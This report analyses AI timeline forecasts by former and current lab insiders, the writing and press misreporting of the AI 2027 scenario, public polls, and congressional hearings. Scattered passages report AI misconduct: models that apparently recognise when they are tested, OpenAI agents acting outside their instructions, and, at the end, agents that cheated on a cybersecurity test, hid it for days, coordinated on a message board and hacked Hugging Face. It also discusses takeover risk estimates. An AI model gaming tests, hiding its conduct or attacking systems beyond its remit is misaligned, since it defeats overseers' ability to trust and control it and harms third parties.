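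Dan Selsam published *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) the same month, while still working at OpenAI, where he had spent almost five years developing ways for models to reason and to learn from less data. He had expected language models to seem ordinary once people understood their limits, as earlier AI methods had. He still considers them far worse than people at learning from experience, but no longer thinks this limits the danger much. His main fear is that models now recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in tests will soon be almost no evidence of how they would behave unwatched.

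Selsam is alarmed, but he is cautious about timing. He sees "a real possibility" of another dramatic improvement in the next few years. AI has greatly sped up coding, but research also involves interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding what to scale up, and waiting for large experiments to finish. He writes that for these tasks "there is no clear trend to extrapolate yet".

Paul Christiano has worked both inside and outside the companies. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He later worked on AI safety for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He gave a series of estimates over the following ten weeks:

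| Date | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September | Irreversible loss of control within three years | 15% |
| Week of 9 November | AI takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year, if nobody slows down | about one in three |

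The September figures come from a footnote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), where Christiano calls them a statement of belief, not the output of a model. The coin flip comes from a lecture in Toronto that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. The last two come from an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

Only the first and fourth rows cover roughly the same question, and Christiano's estimate more than doubled between them. The coin-flip estimate assumes a race at full speed, so it doesn't show that the 15% had risen to 50%. In the lecture, Christiano also called a takeover within three years a "high risk" without assuming such a race, and said he hoped governments would slow AI down.

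These risk estimates include a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because AI can't take over within three years unless it becomes powerful enough by then. Christiano is much less sure of the date than the headlines suggest. In September he thought that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

### Are the critics' dates earlier than the companies'?

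Company leaders have also forecast when AGI will arrive. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that the company was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to testify before Senate committee on AI*. In 2016, his co-founder Greg Brockman had estimated that AGI was 10 to 100 years away. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind and now its chair, said in January 2026 that there was about an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

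Some insiders expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, estimated that an AI that learns as well as a person and goes on to surpass people was five to twenty years away. Both forecasts predate any developments in 2026.

| Person | Position at the time | Date of statement | Forecast |
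|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Had left OpenAI | September 2024 | AGI plausible in as little as three years |
| Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 2025 | AGI by January 2029 |
| Karpathy | Had left OpenAI | October 2025 | AGI in about ten years |
| Sutskever | Had left OpenAI to run a rival | November 2025 | Superhuman learner in 5 to 20 years |
| Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Even chance of AGI by the end of the decade |
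| Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028, if trends continue |
| Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI | September 2026 | About a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 |

The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but the critics don't give clearly earlier dates than the people they criticise. Kokotajlo's date in September was about the same as Altman's. The two sides disagree about whether the companies can be trusted to handle what both expect, and a reader could accept either side's view on that without changing their own timeline.

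Insiders' forecasts also varied. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) drew on two and a half years on OpenAI's board to report that many of the scientists and engineers at the leading companies thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Anyone who heard only from Saunders and Aschenbrenner at that time would have been misled about what their former colleagues believed. Toner's own view was that nobody, herself included, knew how long there was to prepare.

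### What do insiders know that outsiders don't?

Insiders' most obvious advantage is seeing models early. Suppose an employee uses each new model six months before the public does. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the latest reported pace, the employee's model can handle tasks about three times as long as any public model can (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). This helps the employee judge how fast AI is improving, but the advantage disappears six months after they leave. A year after they leave, the public has models that can handle tasks about three times as long as the former employee's last model could.

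By that standard, Kokotajlo's direct knowledge of OpenAI's models is long out of date. He left a year before the company released o3, whose time horizon was a small fraction of that of today's models. Saunders's September 2024 forecast already relied partly on public news. He had left OpenAI seven months earlier, and he cited a model that the company had announced a few days before he spoke. The model had done better than he had at an international programming contest he had trained for at school.

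Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The gossip may have some value, but readers were mistaken if they assumed the essay revealed OpenAI's secret plans.

Kokotajlo's forecasts give a rough idea of how much working at OpenAI affected his timelines. His median for AGI was only two years earlier while he worked there than before he joined, and ChatGPT's launch may explain some of that change. He made his most admired predictions, in *What 2026 Looks Like*, before he had any inside access.

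In 2024 outsiders had little idea how much AI was speeding up the companies' own research, so staff had a bigger advantage over them than they do now. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on it, METR has studied Anthropic from the inside, and OpenAI has announced a target date for an automated AI researcher.

Even Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, cites public evidence. When he argued in September that full automation might be close, he linked to OpenAI's published forecast. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view because of hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a month, and METR's findings at Anthropic. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. He may know more than he can say, but readers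 can check the reasons he gave.

The companies still decide what to publish. According to Kokotajlo, METR could investigate only one of several incidents in which groups of OpenAI's agents had acted outside their instructions, and it had six days on site to do so. A company can also publish figures that make its progress look good and leave out the experiments that failed. An employee who knows that the last three attempts at some improvement failed has information that would lengthen timelines, but people don't resign in protest over failed experiments.

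Research plans probably stay valuable for longer than first-hand knowledge of models, because an idea may take a year or more to turn into a product, but they don't reliably stay secret. Christiano told Patel that outsiders with very little skill had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to copy most of their algorithmic work. If he's right, some inside information is hidden mainly from the public.

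Outsiders still lack a description of how staff do their work. Selsam writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage properly with the model's explanations of its own work. Coxon described the end of his time at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself, and said that people no longer check AI-written code very carefully (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Both remarks help to interpret the published figures, though neither gives a date. If staff accept more AI work without checking it, the amount of work AI does will rise faster than research improves. Selsam's list of what AI has not yet sped up is at least as useful for forecasting as his warning, but got much less attention.

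### What may they disclose?

A departing researcher may be under two kinds of restriction. A confidentiality agreement protects the company's secrets, such as training methods and the abilities of unreleased models. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it reveals no secret. OpenAI used to include both in its exit terms and backed them with a threat to take back shares.

The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

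- No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial retaliation for it.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- A culture in which staff can discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

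The last is the most demanding because it would let an employee decide when the channels had failed. Under the letter, however, concerns should go through a proper anonymous process first, once one exists.

Ordinary whistleblower law offered AI company staff little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and building a dangerous AI system was usually legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, added protection for employees who warn the authorities, or certain people inside the company, of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

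But the act's special protection is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Coxon worked on training models, so he probably wouldn't have qualified. The protection also doesn't cover public posts. Forecasts are also an awkward subject for whistleblowing. "I think we will automate our own research by 2028" is neither a violation nor, by itself, a specific danger, even though it may be the most important thing the employee knows.

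The remaining restrictions affect what the public hears. A former employee who may share an opinion but not the evidence for it can predict when transformative AI will arrive, but has to leave out the best reasons for the prediction. Listeners then have to decide how far to trust the person, which is a poor substitute for examining the argument. In *Openness on OpenAI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked with OpenAI as a visiting researcher, asked what former employees should be allowed or encouraged to share, and said he didn't know the answer.

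Requirements on companies would probably do more for forecasting than protections for individual staff. Toner asked for outside audits and for companies to be required to disclose their test results and how they use their models internally. The public could then get this information without waiting for an employee to resign.

### Are they talking up the product?

People most often discount what insiders say because insiders have a financial stake. Companies raise billions on the expectation that AI will become enormously powerful, and employees hold shares. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune reports that sceptics think even talk of danger serves to make the products seem all-powerful, while Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

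This objection is strongest against current company leaders who announce early dates. A chief executive who tells investors that AGI is three years away gains from saying so whether or not it's true. The objection is much weaker against people who gave up money to speak, as Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

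Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong about the future. It's also a slightly ambiguous signal in this case. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone by 2035 has less use for a fortune than most people do. (On the other hand, someone who thinks Anthropic is about to build the most valuable technology in history is giving up rather more than the current share price.)

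Doubters have financial interests as well. Yann LeCun, a critic of language models, left Meta to start a company that works on an alternative. Sutskever runs a company that depends on investors believing in superintelligence, yet his forecast range extends to twenty years. Money probably affects what people emphasise in public, but an insider's shareholdings are not a reliable guide to their forecast.

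Statements deserve more weight when they really are against a company's interest. Hubinger said publicly that his employer, Anthropic, had no plan for superintelligence shortly before it hoped to sell shares. That seems like it could hurt the company, but candour also fits Anthropic's image, since it has always presented itself as the company that takes the danger seriously. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that a few days later, Altman and Amodei both called for AI development to slow down and OpenAI decided to delay its share sale. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the call, because a company risks little by calling for everyone to slow down if nobody expects it to happen.

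Kokotajlo proposes a way to check whether AI company leaders mean it when they say they want to slow down. He cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. They could cut that share to, for example, 10%, which would visibly slow their progress towards automating research. At the end of September he saw no sign of such a slowdown. A reader can therefore believe that the leaders expect powerful AI soon, since that fits how their companies use computing power, and still doubt that they want to slow down.

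### Did they believe it before they arrived?

OpenAI's founders set it up to build AGI, and people who think AGI is a fantasy are unlikely to apply. Staff can therefore agree that AGI is coming without having any inside information. Suppose 20% of the world's qualified researchers expect AGI within five years, and they are four times as likely as the others to join a leading company. Then half of the company's researchers will already hold that view when they join, so an outsider would be wrong to attribute it to what they've seen inside.

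Some people certainly held their views about AI before they took roles at AI companies. Kokotajlo expected AGI by 2029 before he joined OpenAI, and Christiano worried about losing control of AI long before he had a seat on its board. They may still be right, because the people who understand a technology best may also be the first to see where it's going and want to work on it. But their roles at the companies add little to the arguments they already had.

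Changes of mind among staff are more informative, because companies' hiring choices can't explain them. Selsam had expected language models to become a mundane technology, but changed his mind after nearly five years of building them. He and Coxon both worked on making models more capable, so neither fits the usual picture of a safety researcher whose career depends on the danger being real.

Selection also occurs when people leave. Fortune (2024) reported in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up". When worried staff leave and less worried staff stay, former employees will sound more alarmed than current ones even if nobody changes their mind, so a survey of either group alone would be misleading. Some departures have little to do with timelines. Alex Turner left Google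 DeepMind in June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon, although he puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

### How many independent opinions are there?

Insiders who agree have often been talking to each other. Kokotajlo and Saunders worked at the same company and signed the same letter. Kokotajlo quoted Selsam's statement within weeks of its publication. METR, whose findings helped change Christiano's mind, began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. If five such people give similar dates, their forecasts may reflect only one or two independent opinions.

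Close ties among forecasters are less of a problem when outsiders can check the evidence they cite. METR's measurements would be worth studying even if everyone who produced them were close friends with Christiano. The ties are more of a problem for estimates with no measurement behind them, such as a 10% chance of takeover within a year, because people who spend years discussing such numbers together can easily settle on similar ones.

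This small circle also includes dissenters, among them Karpathy, Sutskever and the many researchers whom Toner described as expecting AGI in 10 or 20 years. Aaronson's impression was that OpenAI staff were earnest about making AI go well, though he admitted he had mostly met people who cared about safety. His impression counts against the theory that they privately laugh at their own warnings, but it has no bearing on whether their dates are right.

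### Who gets heard?

Thousands of people work at the leading AI companies, but the public knows the forecasts of perhaps a dozen. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people because he said his employers were gambling with everyone's lives. An engineer who leaves believing that AGI is probably fifteen years away and that the company is managing reasonably well would not make news. The insiders the public hears from would therefore be more alarmed than AI company staff as a whole, even if they were all honest and careful.

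Individuals may also exaggerate to get attention, but the evidence for this is mixed. Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter stayed anonymous, so they got no fame from it. Christiano put his first estimates in a footnote and warned against reading them as precise. He was much more dramatic later, when he told the audience in Toronto that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

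A different complaint is that people like Christiano don't act as if they believe what they say. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) argues that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warning, and asks why researchers who expect catastrophe don't pull the wires out of the walls. When he joined, Christiano said that OpenAI wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and that he could do more about it from inside. Coxon drew the opposite conclusion from similar beliefs. Their choices reveal little about when superintelligence will arrive, because someone who expected it next year could sensibly make either one.

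An insider's forecast is most useful when the insider works at the company now, or left within the past few months, and describes something specific that outsiders can't see. Selsam's account of what AI does and doesn't speed up meets that test better than any of the predicted dates. Kokotajlo's forecasts deserve attention because of his track record and because he explains his reasoning. Both reasons would hold equally if he had never worked at OpenAI.

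## How do forecasts reach the public, and what gets lost?

Most people hear about AI timelines from a headline or a podcast, and by then a forecaster's spread of probabilities has usually become a single year. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, whose authors kept publishing new forecasts after it came out and recorded how journalists misreported them.

### What is *AI 2027*?

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the story online on 3 April 2025. It opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can order a burrito, and follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AI is close to automating all coding, and China steals it. The AI then starts to improve itself, and the company's researchers notice signs that its goals no longer match theirs. After someone leaks this evidence to the *New York Times*, a committee of officials and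 executives votes on whether to slow down.

At that point the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI runs practically everything by 2030 and kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and people survive with a good deal of luck.

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw everything away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more fun to read.

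The authors wrote the race ending first, and added the other partly because they worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but according to Lifland, they couldn't find a version in which governments behaved believably.

### Why tell a story?

Lifland told AXRP that plenty of people talked about an AI takeover, but hardly anyone had worked through what one would look like from beginning to end. Writing a story means deciding details that a table of probabilities can leave out, such as who steals what and how the president responds, and these give readers something definite to disagree with. Lifland also expected a story to feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument.

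A realistic story can't consist only of likely events. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 0.63,

so a story without any such event is less realistic than one with it. The authors therefore included details that they thought improbable. They gave the AI one specific set of goals, for example, although Lifland remembers giving it only a 10% or 20% chance of being right, because any other specific set would have been unlikely too.

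*AI 2027* spread much further than its authors had expected. By their count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Lifland puts the attention it received at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

Some readers did use AI 2027 the way its authors hoped. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, goes through the story period by period. Its writer agrees completely with the account of mid-2025, objects to merging several very different companies into OpenBrain, and expects slightly slower progress, fiercer competition and worse security. Debating these details is more useful than arguing about whether AI is dangerous in general. But Lifland wanted more of this kind of debate. The authors had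 offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, and he found the entries less exciting than he had hoped.

### What detail does to a reader

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but easier to believe. If a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8¹⁰).

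The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a 1982 conference, they asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations that year. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the first to happen too. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, and 0.14% for the break alone.

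The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and *AI 2027* gives its readers reasons of that kind throughout. A reader who had never considered that AI might do AI research could still reasonably raise their estimate after reading how it would work. Nobody seems to have measured how much readers raised their estimates, so it's hard to know whether they raised them too much.

The title caused a more specific problem because it named a single year. Lifland thinks it helped focus people on the date more than the group had expected. He is glad that many readers learned AGI could come soon, but some of them fixated on 2027 itself. Kokotajlo has since said that, of the titles he favoured, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better in hindsight. That title doesn't include a year, though it might well have attracted fewer readers for that reason.

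### How the likeliest year became a deadline

*AI 2027* was published with a footnote that put the authors' median somewhat later than the story's date and added, "This scenario depicts something like our mode" (quoted in *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*). Six weeks later, the *New York Times* ran Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, under a headline that left out this qualification: "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

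In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now expected AGI "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. On 22 November, more than seven months after the scenario went online, the authors added their note to the foreword, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their median estimates had been later.

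On 31 December the group released its new model, which gave much later dates, mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The model's website opened with results based on Lifland's inputs and gave his name next to the graphs, but journalists attributed the results to Kokotajlo, who was much better known.

The headlines followed within days. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The *Guardian*, whose article also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent did quote his explanation that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

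At the end of January the AI Futures Project published a list of the errors, with the outlets that had made them:

- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the group had been confident about 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with a result that the new model had calculated from median inputs.
- The same four newspapers presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's.

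Together these errors made a modest revision look enormous:

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | Two to three years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About three and a half years |
| A common version in the press | 2027 | 2034 | Seven years |

The 2027 in the bottom row is the single year several authors thought most likely for AGI. The 2034 is a date for superintelligence, a harder milestone, and probably came from the results with Lifland's inputs. The difference between the two dates therefore doesn't show how much anyone's forecast changed.

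The forecasters were partly to blame. They admit they hadn't made their old medians or new modal year easy to find. Their website now opens with Kokotajlo's results. But a reporter could have avoided the worst mistake by reading the label beside the graph.

### Was the scenario "postponed"?

Gary Marcus took the later dates as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that American policy and much of the economy had come to be based on "a fantasy". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was furious at having been misled. He also complained that the podcasts that covered the scenario had refused to let him respond to it.

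Calling a revised forecast a postponement implies that the event had been scheduled. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even after moving his median to 2030. The group had never promised AGI in the scenario's year, and after the revision it considered that year less likely but still possible.

Marcus had a better argument in spring 2025, when he called the scenario conceivable but much less likely than a different future. That is true of any story this detailed, and the authors would agree. He later wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was", which is a far more confident forecast than the one he was criticising.

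Krishnan's complaint is easier to sympathise with. An official with ten minutes for the subject would have remembered the year and the story from *AI 2027*, but probably missed the qualification, which was in a footnote. Krishnan may have read the story as a prediction for 2027, as its title suggests.

Marcus also described *AI 2027* as practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the belief that AGI is imminent helps them raise money. *AI 2027* obviously wasn't intended to do that. It could still have had that effect, but Marcus offers no evidence that it influenced any investor.

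### 2034 in October, 2027 in November

The number 2034 outlasted the forecasts it came from. Early reports such as TechCentral.ie's correctly attached it to superintelligence. On 12 October 2026 Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years were wrong, as was the milestone. (Further down, the article itself gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence.)

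The report was also out of date. In April the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and had made its dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier. In August it moved its dates slightly earlier again. A reader of Voss's article would have thought that Kokotajlo, the best-known pessimist about AI, was backing away from his forecasts, when he had been growing more worried for half a year.

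The opposite error appeared four weeks later. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli quotes this range accurately, then shortens it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027". The short version turns roughly even odds into a prediction and replaces TED-AI with superintelligence, a harder milestone.

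Tadepalli argues that METR's findings at Anthropic show AI research speeding up, but provide no evidence that an AI which excels at research will soon excel at everything else. This objection doesn't depend on the summary. Anyone who read only the title, or a report of it, would miss the objection and see two people disagreeing over which year to forecast.

The forecasters had invited it this time, too. The second half of their post's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text gives the range of 35–65% and the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

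News headlines often avoid outright error by using wording that can hardly be false. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports in its headline that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That is true whether they put the chance at 60% or 2%.

Reporting a forecast as a single year can also hide how much two forecasters agree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil by saying that Kokotajlo, "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so the two appear to be thirteen years apart. But Patel also gives their probabilities for the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. According to Patel, they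 agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, and that either number was high enough for society to need a plan.

The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), also has a year in its title, but it describes what they think governments *should* do. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario only because the United States and China delay it; otherwise it would have come in 2030. The subtitle, *Plan A*, is meant to mark the scenario as a recommendation, but readers who remember *AI 2027* as a prediction could easily mistake 2040 for the group's new forecast.

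### What does the public believe?

Pollsters rarely ask the public when transformative AI will arrive. Anthropic's survey, described earlier, comes closest. It found that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly on how fast it would improve. Anthropic surveyed both groups in August 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the public's figure might be higher now.

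Other polls ask about speed or danger without mentioning a year:

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expect it |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | The pace at which AI is developing | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

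AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that majorities in both political parties hold this view. A parent worried about homework or a call-centre worker worried about redundancy can agree without having any view about AGI, so the answer doesn't imply belief in a short timeline.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) includes the Quinnipiac result, which needs similar care. The result combines people who are "somewhat" concerned with those who are "very" concerned, and it measures concern rather than how likely people think a disaster is. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of disaster in 2080 could still be somewhat concerned.

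Questions that name a danger also get much stronger answers than questions that don't. At the end of 2025, when a pollster asked Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, only 0.6% named technology. Quinnipiac's 73% came nine months later, and attitudes may have hardened by then, but the gap is due far more to the question than to any such change. Many people seem to worry about AI mainly when somebody brings it up.

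### Do dates and stories change minds?

Few experiments have tested how forecasts affect public opinion, and none has used a story like *AI 2027*. The most direct test is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They randomly assigned about 2,400 American adults to read that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or to read no forecast. The forecasts made people somewhat more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. If that holds more widely, forecasting an earlier date won't by itself do much to build support for government action.

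For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how people react to the content of warnings about AI, rather than to forecast dates. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

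Both studies used short texts, and participants responded before AI agents could do a week's work or AI had solved a famous open problem. A forecast of transformative AI by 2030 probably sounds less far-fetched now than it did then. An experiment could give some people *AI 2027* and others a table of its authors' probabilities, then ask both groups a month later when they expect AGI and what they remember. This would cost far less than writing the scenario did.

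## How have timelines entered government?

Dates for AGI have mostly reached governments through AI companies' submissions and the testimony of invited witnesses. These dates are easy to find in the public record, but laws or programmes that exist because of them are much harder to find. In 2025 people in Washington usually linked short timelines to competition with China. By autumn 2026 more of them were using similar timelines to argue for controlling AI or slowing it down.

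### The first forecasts in Washington

The boldest early proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies. The commission urged speed because China might reach AGI first, but it didn't forecast when either country would. Aschenbrenner had drawn a similar comparison in *Situational Awareness* five months earlier, but that doesn't show that the commission got the idea from him.

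Congress has not funded a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI.

In its March 2025 submission to the White House's science office, Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for federal testing of models for national security risks, stricter export controls on chips, better security at AI companies, faster adoption of AI by government, better economic data, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The date matters most for the power request, because plants and grid connections take years to build, while economic data would be worth collecting on any timeline.

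The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, included federal evaluation of models, tighter enforcement of chip controls and a bigger power grid. It gave no date for AGI. The White House had received more than 10,000 submissions, and many people wanted some of the same measures for other reasons, so the overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic's forecast persuaded anyone.

A witness can also raise the possibility of early AGI without forecasting it. In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers "in the next few years". Officials can plan for such an announcement without agreeing on how likely it is.

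Vice President Vance is the most senior official known to have read a detailed forecast, *AI 2027*. When the journalist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. He didn't endorse the scenario's date or announce any action in response to it, so his remarks don't show that the forecast changed policy.

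### The China committee's hearing

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, presented the company's forecast to Congress on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he said in his opening statement that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Under questioning, he was more definite, saying "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive."

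Clark used the date to set deadlines. He wanted standard tests for national security risks within a year, so that they would be ready before powerful AI arrived, and he told members to work backwards from the goal of 50 gigawatts by 2027. But when Representative Ro Khanna asked whether outside checks should be compulsory for some high-risk uses, Clark thought it was too early to say, because experts had to agree on the tests first. Settling the tests first is reasonable if there is plenty of time, but on Clark's own timeline, powerful AI would probably have arrived before any compulsory checks.

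Clark also applied the short timeline to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress was then considering. He argued that, without a federal framework, states should keep the option of acting. Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. Opponents of the ban talked mostly about children, consumers, artists and the rights of states, which makes it hard to credit the forecasts for the result. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closer to an argument about timelines when she objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, but someone who expects AGI in 2050 could make the same argument from uncertainty.

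The other witnesses gave no dates. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but cited a "San Francisco consensus" that it might come before anyone was ready. He wanted tighter controls on chips, a classified programme to test for loss of control, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable AI looked imminent. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for a red line, Beall named the point at which AI research is automated and AI could build its own successors.

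Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, thought it difficult or impossible to predict how AI would develop, but he didn't conclude that the country should be cautious. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over possible harms and go too slowly.

### The Senate hearing of September 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI". In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The hearing's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, wanted to know who should pay when an AI agent causes damage.

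*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports METR president Chris Painter's account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter said the attack was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

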